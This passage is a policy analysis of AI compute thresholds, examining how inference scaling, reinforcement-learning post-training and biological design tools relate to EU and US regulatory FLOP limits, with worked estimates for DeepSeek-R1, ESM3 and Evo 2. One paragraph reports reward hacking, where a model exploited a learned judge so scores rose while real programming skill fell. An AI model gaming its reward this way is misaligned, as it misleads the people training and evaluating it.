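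Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on four benchmarks and matched them with estimates of each model's training compute. He grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training compute. However, 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25, and 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders. Both ratios are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but they come from one score on one benchmark.

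The extra inference may also require a smaller increase in operations than in tokens. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, as it does when developers aim for the lowest error from a given amount of training compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. Each token takes about a third as many operations, so 14 times the tokens take about 4.5 times the operations. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are a rough measure of compute and that most of the training figures for closed models are estimates.

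He found plateaus among models from every period he examined. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score. But the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time, so newer models could use more inference before they stopped improving. The plateaus are also weaker evidence than they seem about what determined users could achieve, because he analysed single runs of each benchmark and left out repeated attempts with a checker.

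The amount of training compute that inference compute could replace also varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much from extra reasoning as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally benefited more on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that longer reasoning alone won't let a small model catch up on the most difficult tasks.

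He concludes that compute thresholds remain useful, since models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. This supports the argument that new dangers will tend to appear first in heavily trained models, but it doesn't show that models below a threshold are harmless. If a capability is dangerous when a 10^25 FLOP model first reaches it, it is also dangerous when a 10^24 FLOP model reaches it with 14 times as many tokens, even if better models exist by then.

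### What larger budgets revealed in 2026

Tests of hacking skill show more directly how much performance depends on the token budget. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models' success on its cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed per task. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. The newest models did better still with more than 100 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

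A test with a small budget would have missed those successes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, advises evaluators to use large budgets for recent models. A larger budget makes less difference when the tasks are too easy. In May 2026 AISI reported that, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set, which would take a person up to 12 hours.

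Fifty million tokens is a tiny amount of compute next to a training run. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, it takes

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) = 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

leaving out the extra work for long texts. That is about a millionth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, and an A100 chip at its rated speed could perform it in under three and a half hours. A developer could therefore add the compute of a thousand such tasks to the training total without visibly changing it. Any rule for counting inference has to convert the operations into something else first.

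The price of inference is a weak and shrinking obstacle to using it in place of training. A developer pays to train a model once, whereas users pay for inference every time they run it, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running a combined set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which would take a $10,000 task to about $140 in a year. Other ways of averaging his data gave factors from 27 to 32,000, so it is much clearer that the cost is falling than how fast.

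### Inference at deployment and inference during training

How inference affects a training-compute threshold depends on when the inference happens. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, when the finished model works on a user's request, from inference during training, when a developer runs a model to produce training data for the next one.

In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord offered a rule of thumb for the effect of inference at deployment:

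effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

The weight of 0.7 is close to 1 ÷ 1.4, which matches the exchange rate that Ruiloba Portilla reports. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^27. In February 2025 Ord thought this threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By October he thought it only complicated them, partly because the most capable models would probably still need a lot of compute.

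Heavy inference also changes which dangers matter. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a thief or an open-weight user would find it harder to use the model at scale. But someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers. Ord points out that inference scaling increases the number of models good enough for such uses.

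Inference during training can build the benefit of long reasoning into the model itself. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its neural network could choose moves directly, but it played much better when software used it to search thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind repeatedly had the program play games with search, then trained the network to imitate the stronger moves. By the end, the network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055. Adding search raised the rating to 5,185, far above the best human players.

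Ord thinks developers might improve language models this way, by having a model reason at length and training a new one to give equally good answers quickly. He is unsure it would work, and he noted in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have succeeded. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence is also indirect, because it consists of two trends that don't show that anyone has completed the loop. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data, and falling inference costs make good training material cheaper to generate.

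A screen can deal with inference during training more easily, because the developer uses the compute itself and has finished by the time the model is ready. The European total already includes this compute unless the generated data is public. But Ord reads the EU Act as requiring oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

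### Two ways to count deployment inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. Their baseline is the normal inference compute per request for a "compute-optimal" model, one whose size and training data give the best performance for its training budget. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put this at about 10^11 FLOP. In their example, a developer uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead. They call the excess three orders of magnitude, treat it as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute, and raise the model's total from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, above the European threshold.

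The step from 10^11 to 10^15 is actually four orders of magnitude. This slip doesn't change their answer, since they expect gains on general tasks to level off after about three. The baseline is a more serious problem. A compute-optimal model learns from about 20 tokens per parameter, so its training compute is

C ≈ 6N × 20N = 120N²

At 10^24 FLOP, that gives about 91 billion parameters (N), and one token takes 2N, or 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP. The "per request" baseline is therefore roughly the compute for one token. An ordinary reply of a thousand tokens would use about a thousand times that much, so the rule would treat almost every conversation as heavy inference. A regulator could fix this by using a typical reply as the baseline, but would then have to define a typical reply.

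Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of compute in one score:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call this straightforward but imperfect, and don't propose values for the weights a and b. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, it works like Ord's rule of thumb, except that it uses total inference compute instead of the increase over a baseline.

Suppose the model that the hypothetical company Alder trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP has 100 billion active parameters. An ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If a customer trying to break into a network runs 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, they take 2 × 10^17 FLOP in total, or 1,000 times as much.

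| Rule | Model's total for an ordinary reply | Model's total for the 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Add the inference operations to the training operations | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, with their one-token baseline and general exchange rate | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same rule with an ordinary reply as the baseline | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
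| Ord's rule of thumb, with an ordinary reply as the baseline | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Simple addition has no effect, and the one-token baseline gives the same total for a harmless question as for the attack. The last two rules distinguish the attack from the harmless question and place the model above both the European and American thresholds when the customer makes 100 attempts.

The combined score gives a similar answer. With base-10 logarithms, Alder's model scores 24.6 + 0.7 × 14.3 = 34.6 for the ordinary reply and 24.6 + 0.7 × 17.3 = 36.7 for the attempts. A 10^25 FLOP model using the same compute for an ordinary reply would score 25 + 0.7 × 14.3 = 35.0, so a line set at that score would fall between the two.

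Neither the combined score nor Ord's rule of thumb limits how much inference compute can count in place of training compute. On Ord's rule, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and run with ten million times the usual inference compute would count as nearly 10^27 FLOP. The plateaus make that equivalence very unlikely, and Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the tradeoff works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. A usable rule would need a cap, probably a different one for tasks with a reliable checker.

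### Whose compute, and when

In the example, the customer made the 100 attempts, so it is unclear why Alder should have to notify a regulator about them. If Alder hosts the model, it can monitor and limit how much compute each account uses, although the customer could split the attempts among several accounts. If Alder has published the model's parameters, it can't know about the attempts.

Inference compute also varies from one query to the next, so a rule has to specify which figure counts. The average barely reflects rare queries that use far more compute than usual. If one query in a million uses 1,000 times the ordinary amount, the average rises by only 0.1%. Using the maximum would catch that query, but a downloaded model has no maximum because its user can keep adding attempts.

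The most awkward problem with counting deployment inference toward a compute threshold is timing. Duties such as protecting a model from theft apply during training, when nobody knows how people will run the finished model. Someone could also raise the model's total two years later, without any further training, by writing better search software. Ord's underlying objection, from an earlier essay, is that compute thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, and including deployment inference would make them regulate dangerous uses of objects instead.

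Ord's own suggestion avoids much of this by depending only on how the developer trained the model. A law could cover models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, that were post-trained to use heavy inference. A developer would know at the end of training whether its model qualified. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, so the burden would have been manageable then, though the number has presumably grown.

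However, a developer could get around this suggestion by publishing a model without the training that makes it reason at length and leaving others to add it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that this training can take very little data and compute. And if nearly every new model has had such training, the lower threshold becomes the only one that matters, and it would flag many harmless models.

Regulators could also leave the training-compute count unchanged and test models with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute in risk assessments. AISI's results suggest that for hacking, the budget should be at least 10 million tokens per task. But the code's requirement applies only to models with systemic risk, and under current practice a model such as Alder's doesn't count as one unless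 the Commission designates it.

### What existing rules require

In September 2026 Ansari found that inference does not trigger a duty under any compute-threshold regime in the survey. The survey covers only the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a voluntary British code that is still being developed. It leaves out the three state laws, but their compute thresholds don't count inference by users either. A developer that is already covered may still have to consider inference, as the European code shows.

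Ansari proposes controls at the point of use instead, and rates 20 of them, including monitoring, verification and enforcement. The technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, though it may not be reliable enough for regulators. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who use a lot of inference, as some have proposed for customers who rent chips for training. This would be harder than for training because the companies would have to track huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring individual queries intrudes much more on users' privacy.

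These controls work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't very skilled. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can remove the controls built into it. If that person also owns the chips, no cloud company can count the attempts.

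## Is reinforcement learning cheap enough to stay below the line?

The reinforcement learning behind long reasoning noticeably raises a model's training-compute total only if that stage uses a lot of compute. For DeepSeek's R1, it used so little that the total hardly changed. Leading developers have since used far more, so their totals increasingly reflect it. But the total would still hardly change if someone downloaded a model and added a short run of their own.

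### One round of training

Reinforcement learning is simplest when software can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. In the method that DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, each training step uses 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each. A checking program scores every answer for correctness and format. The training program then compares each answer with the others in its group:

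advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program uses these advantages, rather than solutions written by people, to adjust the parameters so that the right answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It limits how far the model can change in one step.

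If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question. A model that solves a type of problem 10% of the time will get all 16 wrong in 19% of groups, compared with 85% for a model that solves it 1% of the time. As Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out, reinforcement learning therefore works much better on a base model that is already strong.

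The scoring also has to be sound. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score its reasoning tasks because a model can learn to exploit flaws in a learned judge, which researchers call reward hacking. In an example from the supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a learned judge's helpfulness scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. A FLOP count would not have distinguished that run from one with sound scoring.

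### Where the operations go

The model generates its answers by ordinary inference, at about 2N operations per token, and learning from them takes the usual 6N:

compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on

If the training program uses every answer once, generation and learning together take 8N operations per token, and generation accounts for a quarter of them. Generation takes more operations than learning once the developer discards over two-thirds of the tokens, for instance because many groups contain no right answer. Long answers also raise generation's share. Epoch AI calculates that in DeepSeek-V3's design, relating each new token to earlier ones doubles the operations for generation to about 4N per token when answers average 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's method also runs every answer through a frozen copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it,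 which adds roughly 2N per token.

Generation can take up most of the chip time even when it accounts for a minority of the operations, because chips run further below their peak speed when they produce text one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pretraining. If generation runs at 5% and learning at 30%, the 2N operations for generation take twice as much chip time as the 6N for learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore make up a larger share of a developer's training chip-hours than of its training FLOP.

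### DeepSeek-R1 in numbers

DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then produced R1 through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

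R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 39.2% for the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the score rose from 36.2% to 65.9%, and on the contest site Codeforces the rating rose from 1,134 to 2,029. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek-AI attributes R1's weaker results in software engineering to having very little training data of that kind.

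DeepSeek-AI reports that all this took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours. The dollar figure excludes staff costs and earlier experiments on a smaller model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which matches the ratio of chip-hours.

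The FLOP figure is less certain. When R1 came out, DeepSeek had not published the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI borrowed a figure from an earlier DeepSeek project: 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. That gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, and Epoch warned that the borrowed figure was its biggest source of uncertainty. The number DeepSeek later published, 512 answers per step, is 128 times smaller. With Epoch's average of 4,000 tokens per answer, the count becomes

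10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × 8 × (3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This figure is probably too low, since it leaves out the frozen copy and the extra work for long texts, and R1-Zero's answers grew longer late in training. An average of 8,000 tokens per answer and 12N FLOP per token would give 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. As a check, 101,000 chip-hours at the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second would yield 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 at the 5–20% of that peak that Epoch assumed. Epoch's first estimate was therefore almost certainly at least eight times too high.

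| Basis of the estimate | Reinforcement learning | Total with base model | Share of 10^25 line | Share of 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published steps and answers, 4,000 tokens each (R1-Zero only) | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% | 3.3% |
| Published chip-hours for all of R1, at 5–20% of peak | 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 33–34% | 3.3–3.4% |
| Epoch AI's first estimate, doubled to allow for the later stages | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 45% | 4.5% |

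R1 stays well below both thresholds on every estimate. It would have crossed the European threshold only if DeepSeek had used 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, over 60 times the top of the chip-hour range. Without reinforcement learning, R1's total training compute would have been almost the same, but the model would have been far worse at mathematics and programming.

### Epoch AI and Ord on the returns

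In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that reasoning training probably gives more capability per FLOP than pretraining. Its main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra reasoning training and also generated more reasoning before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

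OpenAI has not disclosed these compute figures, and Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. R1-Zero is better documented. Epoch also cites it, but estimates that its reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. The chip-hours suggest a share between 0.5% and 2%, which would strengthen Epoch's case.

Ord interprets the evidence less favourably. In October 2025 he argued that OpenAI's published charts for o1 showed a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raising the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. He combined this with estimates of how far inference can substitute for pretraining, and guessed that a developer would need a millionfold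 increase in reinforcement learning compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. These figures are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and Ord had to infer the scale.

He also thinks most of the improvement comes from letting a model reason for longer, about 30 times longer in one early case, and that training adds a smaller gain at any fixed length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* partly supports this. Turning on extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its output 10 to 20 times longer, and Epoch acknowledges that how much of the gain is due to training rather than longer thinking depends on how much thinking a tester allows. But the two are hard to separate, because a base model without the training may stop improving long before it has used 30 times as many tokens. The training may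 therefore be what makes the extra inference worthwhile.

Epoch and Ord disagree less than it seems, because Epoch's examples use relatively little reinforcement learning compute and Ord is mostly concerned with what happens as that amount grows. For a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, raising reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold, from 8 × 10^20 to 8 × 10^22, adds only 1% to the cumulative total. Another hundredfold increase, to 8 × 10^24, doubles the total to 1.6 × 10^25 and takes the model over the European line. If the trend in Ord's charts held, each hundredfold increase would raise scores by a similar amount until they approached their maximum.

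### Is the stage still cheap?

Controlled experiments support the idea of diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing ways to do reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and on mathematics problems. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 0.21, its ceiling is 0.61 and B is 1. It scores 0.41 at C_mid, 0.574 with ten times as much compute, and 0.606 with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase adds about three percentage points.

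The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with more precise numbers, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same number of operations. For the better methods, they could predict the later part of a run from the earlier part. In one case, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the next 50,000.

It isn't clear that such forecasts work elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary training environments. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the reliability of their fitted curves varied with the training problems and the subject tested. A regulator therefore lacks even a rough general formula, like those available for pretraining, for converting reinforcement learning FLOP into a level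 of capability.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has risen steeply. Khatri and colleagues report that it increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as its pretraining. DeepSeek gave its V3.2 model a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast once it takes up most of a company's chips. American developers reportedly already devote over half their computing to related techniques, which suggests that some have reached that point.

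These budgets show the cost of staying ahead and are a poor guide to the cost of reproducing what leading developers have already done. R1's gains took under $300,000 of chip time in early 2025, and later spending by OpenAI and xAI has not made them more expensive to reproduce. Even the 100,000-GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues, very large by academic standards, used at most about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European line. This assumes a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each of the Nvidia GB200 chips they used.

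### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. They can test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing how many problems each solves at least once. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models on the first attempt but solved fewer problems after many attempts.

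Suppose, for example, that the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and that training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 15% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their experiments, especially in mathematics, but they also found exceptions. One was BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics problems raised its success rate on a single BoxNet attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of BoxNet problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues also reported that prolonged training can widen the range of problems a model solves.

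Cheng and colleagues then compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

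That isn't proof of a new ability, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The BoxNet result has the same weakness, since a problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually go unsolved in 1,024. Cheng and colleagues' own theory explains both results as a change in how often the model uses strategies it already has.

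DeepSeek's evidence can also be read either way. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero as learning to check and revise its work without being shown how, and the word "wait", almost absent early in training, became much more common after step 8,000. But DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some reasoning indirectly from those models.

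This dispute matters to regulators because it affects whether testing a base model can warn them of what later training could produce. If reinforcement learning only raises the odds of answers the base model can already give, evaluators should find most of what a later developer could bring out, provided they give the model thousands of attempts and can check the results. If it adds abilities, the base model could pass every test and still become dangerous after further training that uses little compute. Experiments so far support the first explanation for mathematics and programming, but they can't rule out the second for tasks that the base model almost never completes.

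A model can become more dangerous just by succeeding more often at tasks it could already do. On a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each right 98% of the time finishes 67%. An attacker who can't check the answers also gains far more from a model that is usually right than from one that is right once in a thousand tries. A compute screen misses this improvement just as it would miss a new ability.

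### The developer and the second party

If a developer trains its own model and counts every stage, heavy use of reinforcement learning will show up in its compute total. In January 2025, Caputo doubted that "cumulative" compute in the AI Act could cover reasoning models, but the Commission's guidelines and the state laws have since made clear that reinforcement learning counts. The European total still excludes reward models, though Epoch AI notes that training them can take a lot of compute.

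A second party that trains someone else's open-weight model is in a different position. Cheng and colleagues, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for research. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, with 512 questions per step and 16 answers to each. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, the run would have taken

200 × 512 × 16 × 16,384 × 8 × (1.4 × 10^10) ≈ 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP

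That costs about $15,000 on an H100 chip rented for $1.80 an hour and running at 10% of peak speed. If Alibaba pretrained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, roughly the scale it has reported for this generation, pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Berkeley run added at most 0.1% to that. The run would have to be over 300 times larger to reach the Commission's one-third mark.

| Case | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Total | Does the stage change the European result? |
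|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a small stage | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Developer with a stage as large as pretraining | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Second party adding a short run | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

The threshold still misses the second party's model, because the training that changed it adds almost nothing to the compute count. It also misses the developer's model when the reinforcement-learning stage is small, as R1's was. It no longer misses models whose developers use about as much compute in later stages as in pretraining, provided the law counts the compute used for both generating outputs and learning from them.

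Second parties are still limited by their need for suitable problems and a reliable way to score the answers, which compute doesn't measure. The Berkeley group used 48,000 existing mathematics problems, and training on them consistently improved mathematics but improved some other skills while damaging others. Someone who wanted a better hacking model would probably need hacking tasks, and a pathogen designer would again lack an automatic check on the results.

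## Can biological design tools be screened by compute?

Biological design tools usually do not depend on a large general-purpose model, whereas distillation and short runs of reinforcement learning both start from a model already trained with much more compute. University groups build many biological tools from public data on modest computing budgets, and most laws on advanced AI do not cover them because they are too specialised. A lower compute threshold for biology would flag the largest tools, but nobody has shown that the largest are the most dangerous.

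### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* sorts nearly a hundred models by task. Structure predictors, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Protein-design models propose new sequences to fit a shape or function the user wants. Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and can predict, for example, which stretches switch genes on.

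Some tools combine several of these tasks. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user supplies the known parts and the model fills in the rest. Its developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a marker. Researchers also adapt tools to new purposes, so a law that listed tools by their original task would soon be out of date. For example, DeepMind turned AlphaFold 2 into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a small change in a human protein will disrupt its function.

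Biological design tools need little compute partly because they have less to learn. A protein model covers one subject and uses a small alphabet, while a chatbot must learn grammar, facts, code and dozens of languages. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that narrower uses and data let developers build highly capable design tools with less computing power.

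A FLOP count also leaves out the extensive laboratory work behind the training data. Structure predictors learn from the Protein Data Bank, the main collection of experimentally measured structures, which laboratories obtained slowly and painstakingly. It held about 213,000 entries when Epoch AI counted them.

Suppose a university group trains a protein-design model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens:

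6 × 10^8 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

An A100 chip at its rated speed does that much computation in a little over five hours. Most biological models are about this size or somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. It concluded that progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for the capabilities most open to misuse.

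### How far below the lines they are

The figures below come from Epoch AI unless the table gives another source. The figure for Evo 2, a genome language model from the Arc Institute, is an estimate from the 6ND formula, based on 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion DNA letters of training data, with each letter treated as one token. The parameter count comes from Epoch AI, and the letter count comes from BioAtlas, a website that catalogues biological models.

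| Model | Training compute | Above 10^23 FLOP? | Times smaller than 10^25 | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reported figure in the 2026 survey | 10^17 FLOP | No | 100 million | 1 billion |
| AlphaFold (Pilz and colleagues) | About 10^20 FLOP | No | 100,000 | 1 million |
| ESM3-open, 1.4 billion parameters (6ND, one pass over the data) | 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP | No | 1,500 | 15,000 |
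| ESM2-15B, a protein language model | At least 10^22 FLOP | No | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | 17 | 170 |
| ESM3-large, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 9 | 90 |
| Evo 2 (6ND) | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 4.5 | 45 |

The two ESM3 rows need explanation because a published compute figure for the smallest version almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. To use that much compute, it would have had to go through its 771 billion training tokens about 165 times, whereas the 98-billion-parameter version would have needed fewer than two and a half passes. *Biological AI Is Slipping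 Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) also assigns 10^24 FLOP to the larger version.

The correction matters because EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its paid service, with safety filters. The smallest version, which it released for download and cannot recall, was probably trained with less than even 10^23 FLOP.

Growth in compute may not bring biological design tools over the higher thresholds soon. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest protein and DNA language models had grown 3.7-fold a year since about 2021, more slowly than before. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year, but Epoch's 2026 survey put the largest biological training runs at around 10^24. The top specialised tools, such as structure predictors, used about a tenth as much compute as the top language models. These trends rest on incomplete data.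 An earlier Epoch dataset had compute estimates for only 163 of 361 models, so a regulator might have to ask many developers for a number they had never calculated.

### Too specialised for the law

A biological tool can also fall outside the legal definition of the models a compute threshold covers, however much compute was used to train it. The three American state laws exclude narrow tools in this way.

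The answer is less clear in Europe. Evo 2 and ESM3-large exceed the guidelines' 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models, but such a model should normally also be able to generate language or, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds, turn text into images or video. Whether these two models qualify therefore depends on what counts as language.

Hopkins argues that protein sequences can count as language, because the guidelines do not specify human language and ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot reads and writes words. Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines suggest otherwise. Paragraph 19 justifies the condition by saying that models trained on text or speech can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also exclude models of weather or "physical systems" from the definition. Qureshi and colleagues' reading is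 more natural, although they too would like the Commission to adopt a broader one.

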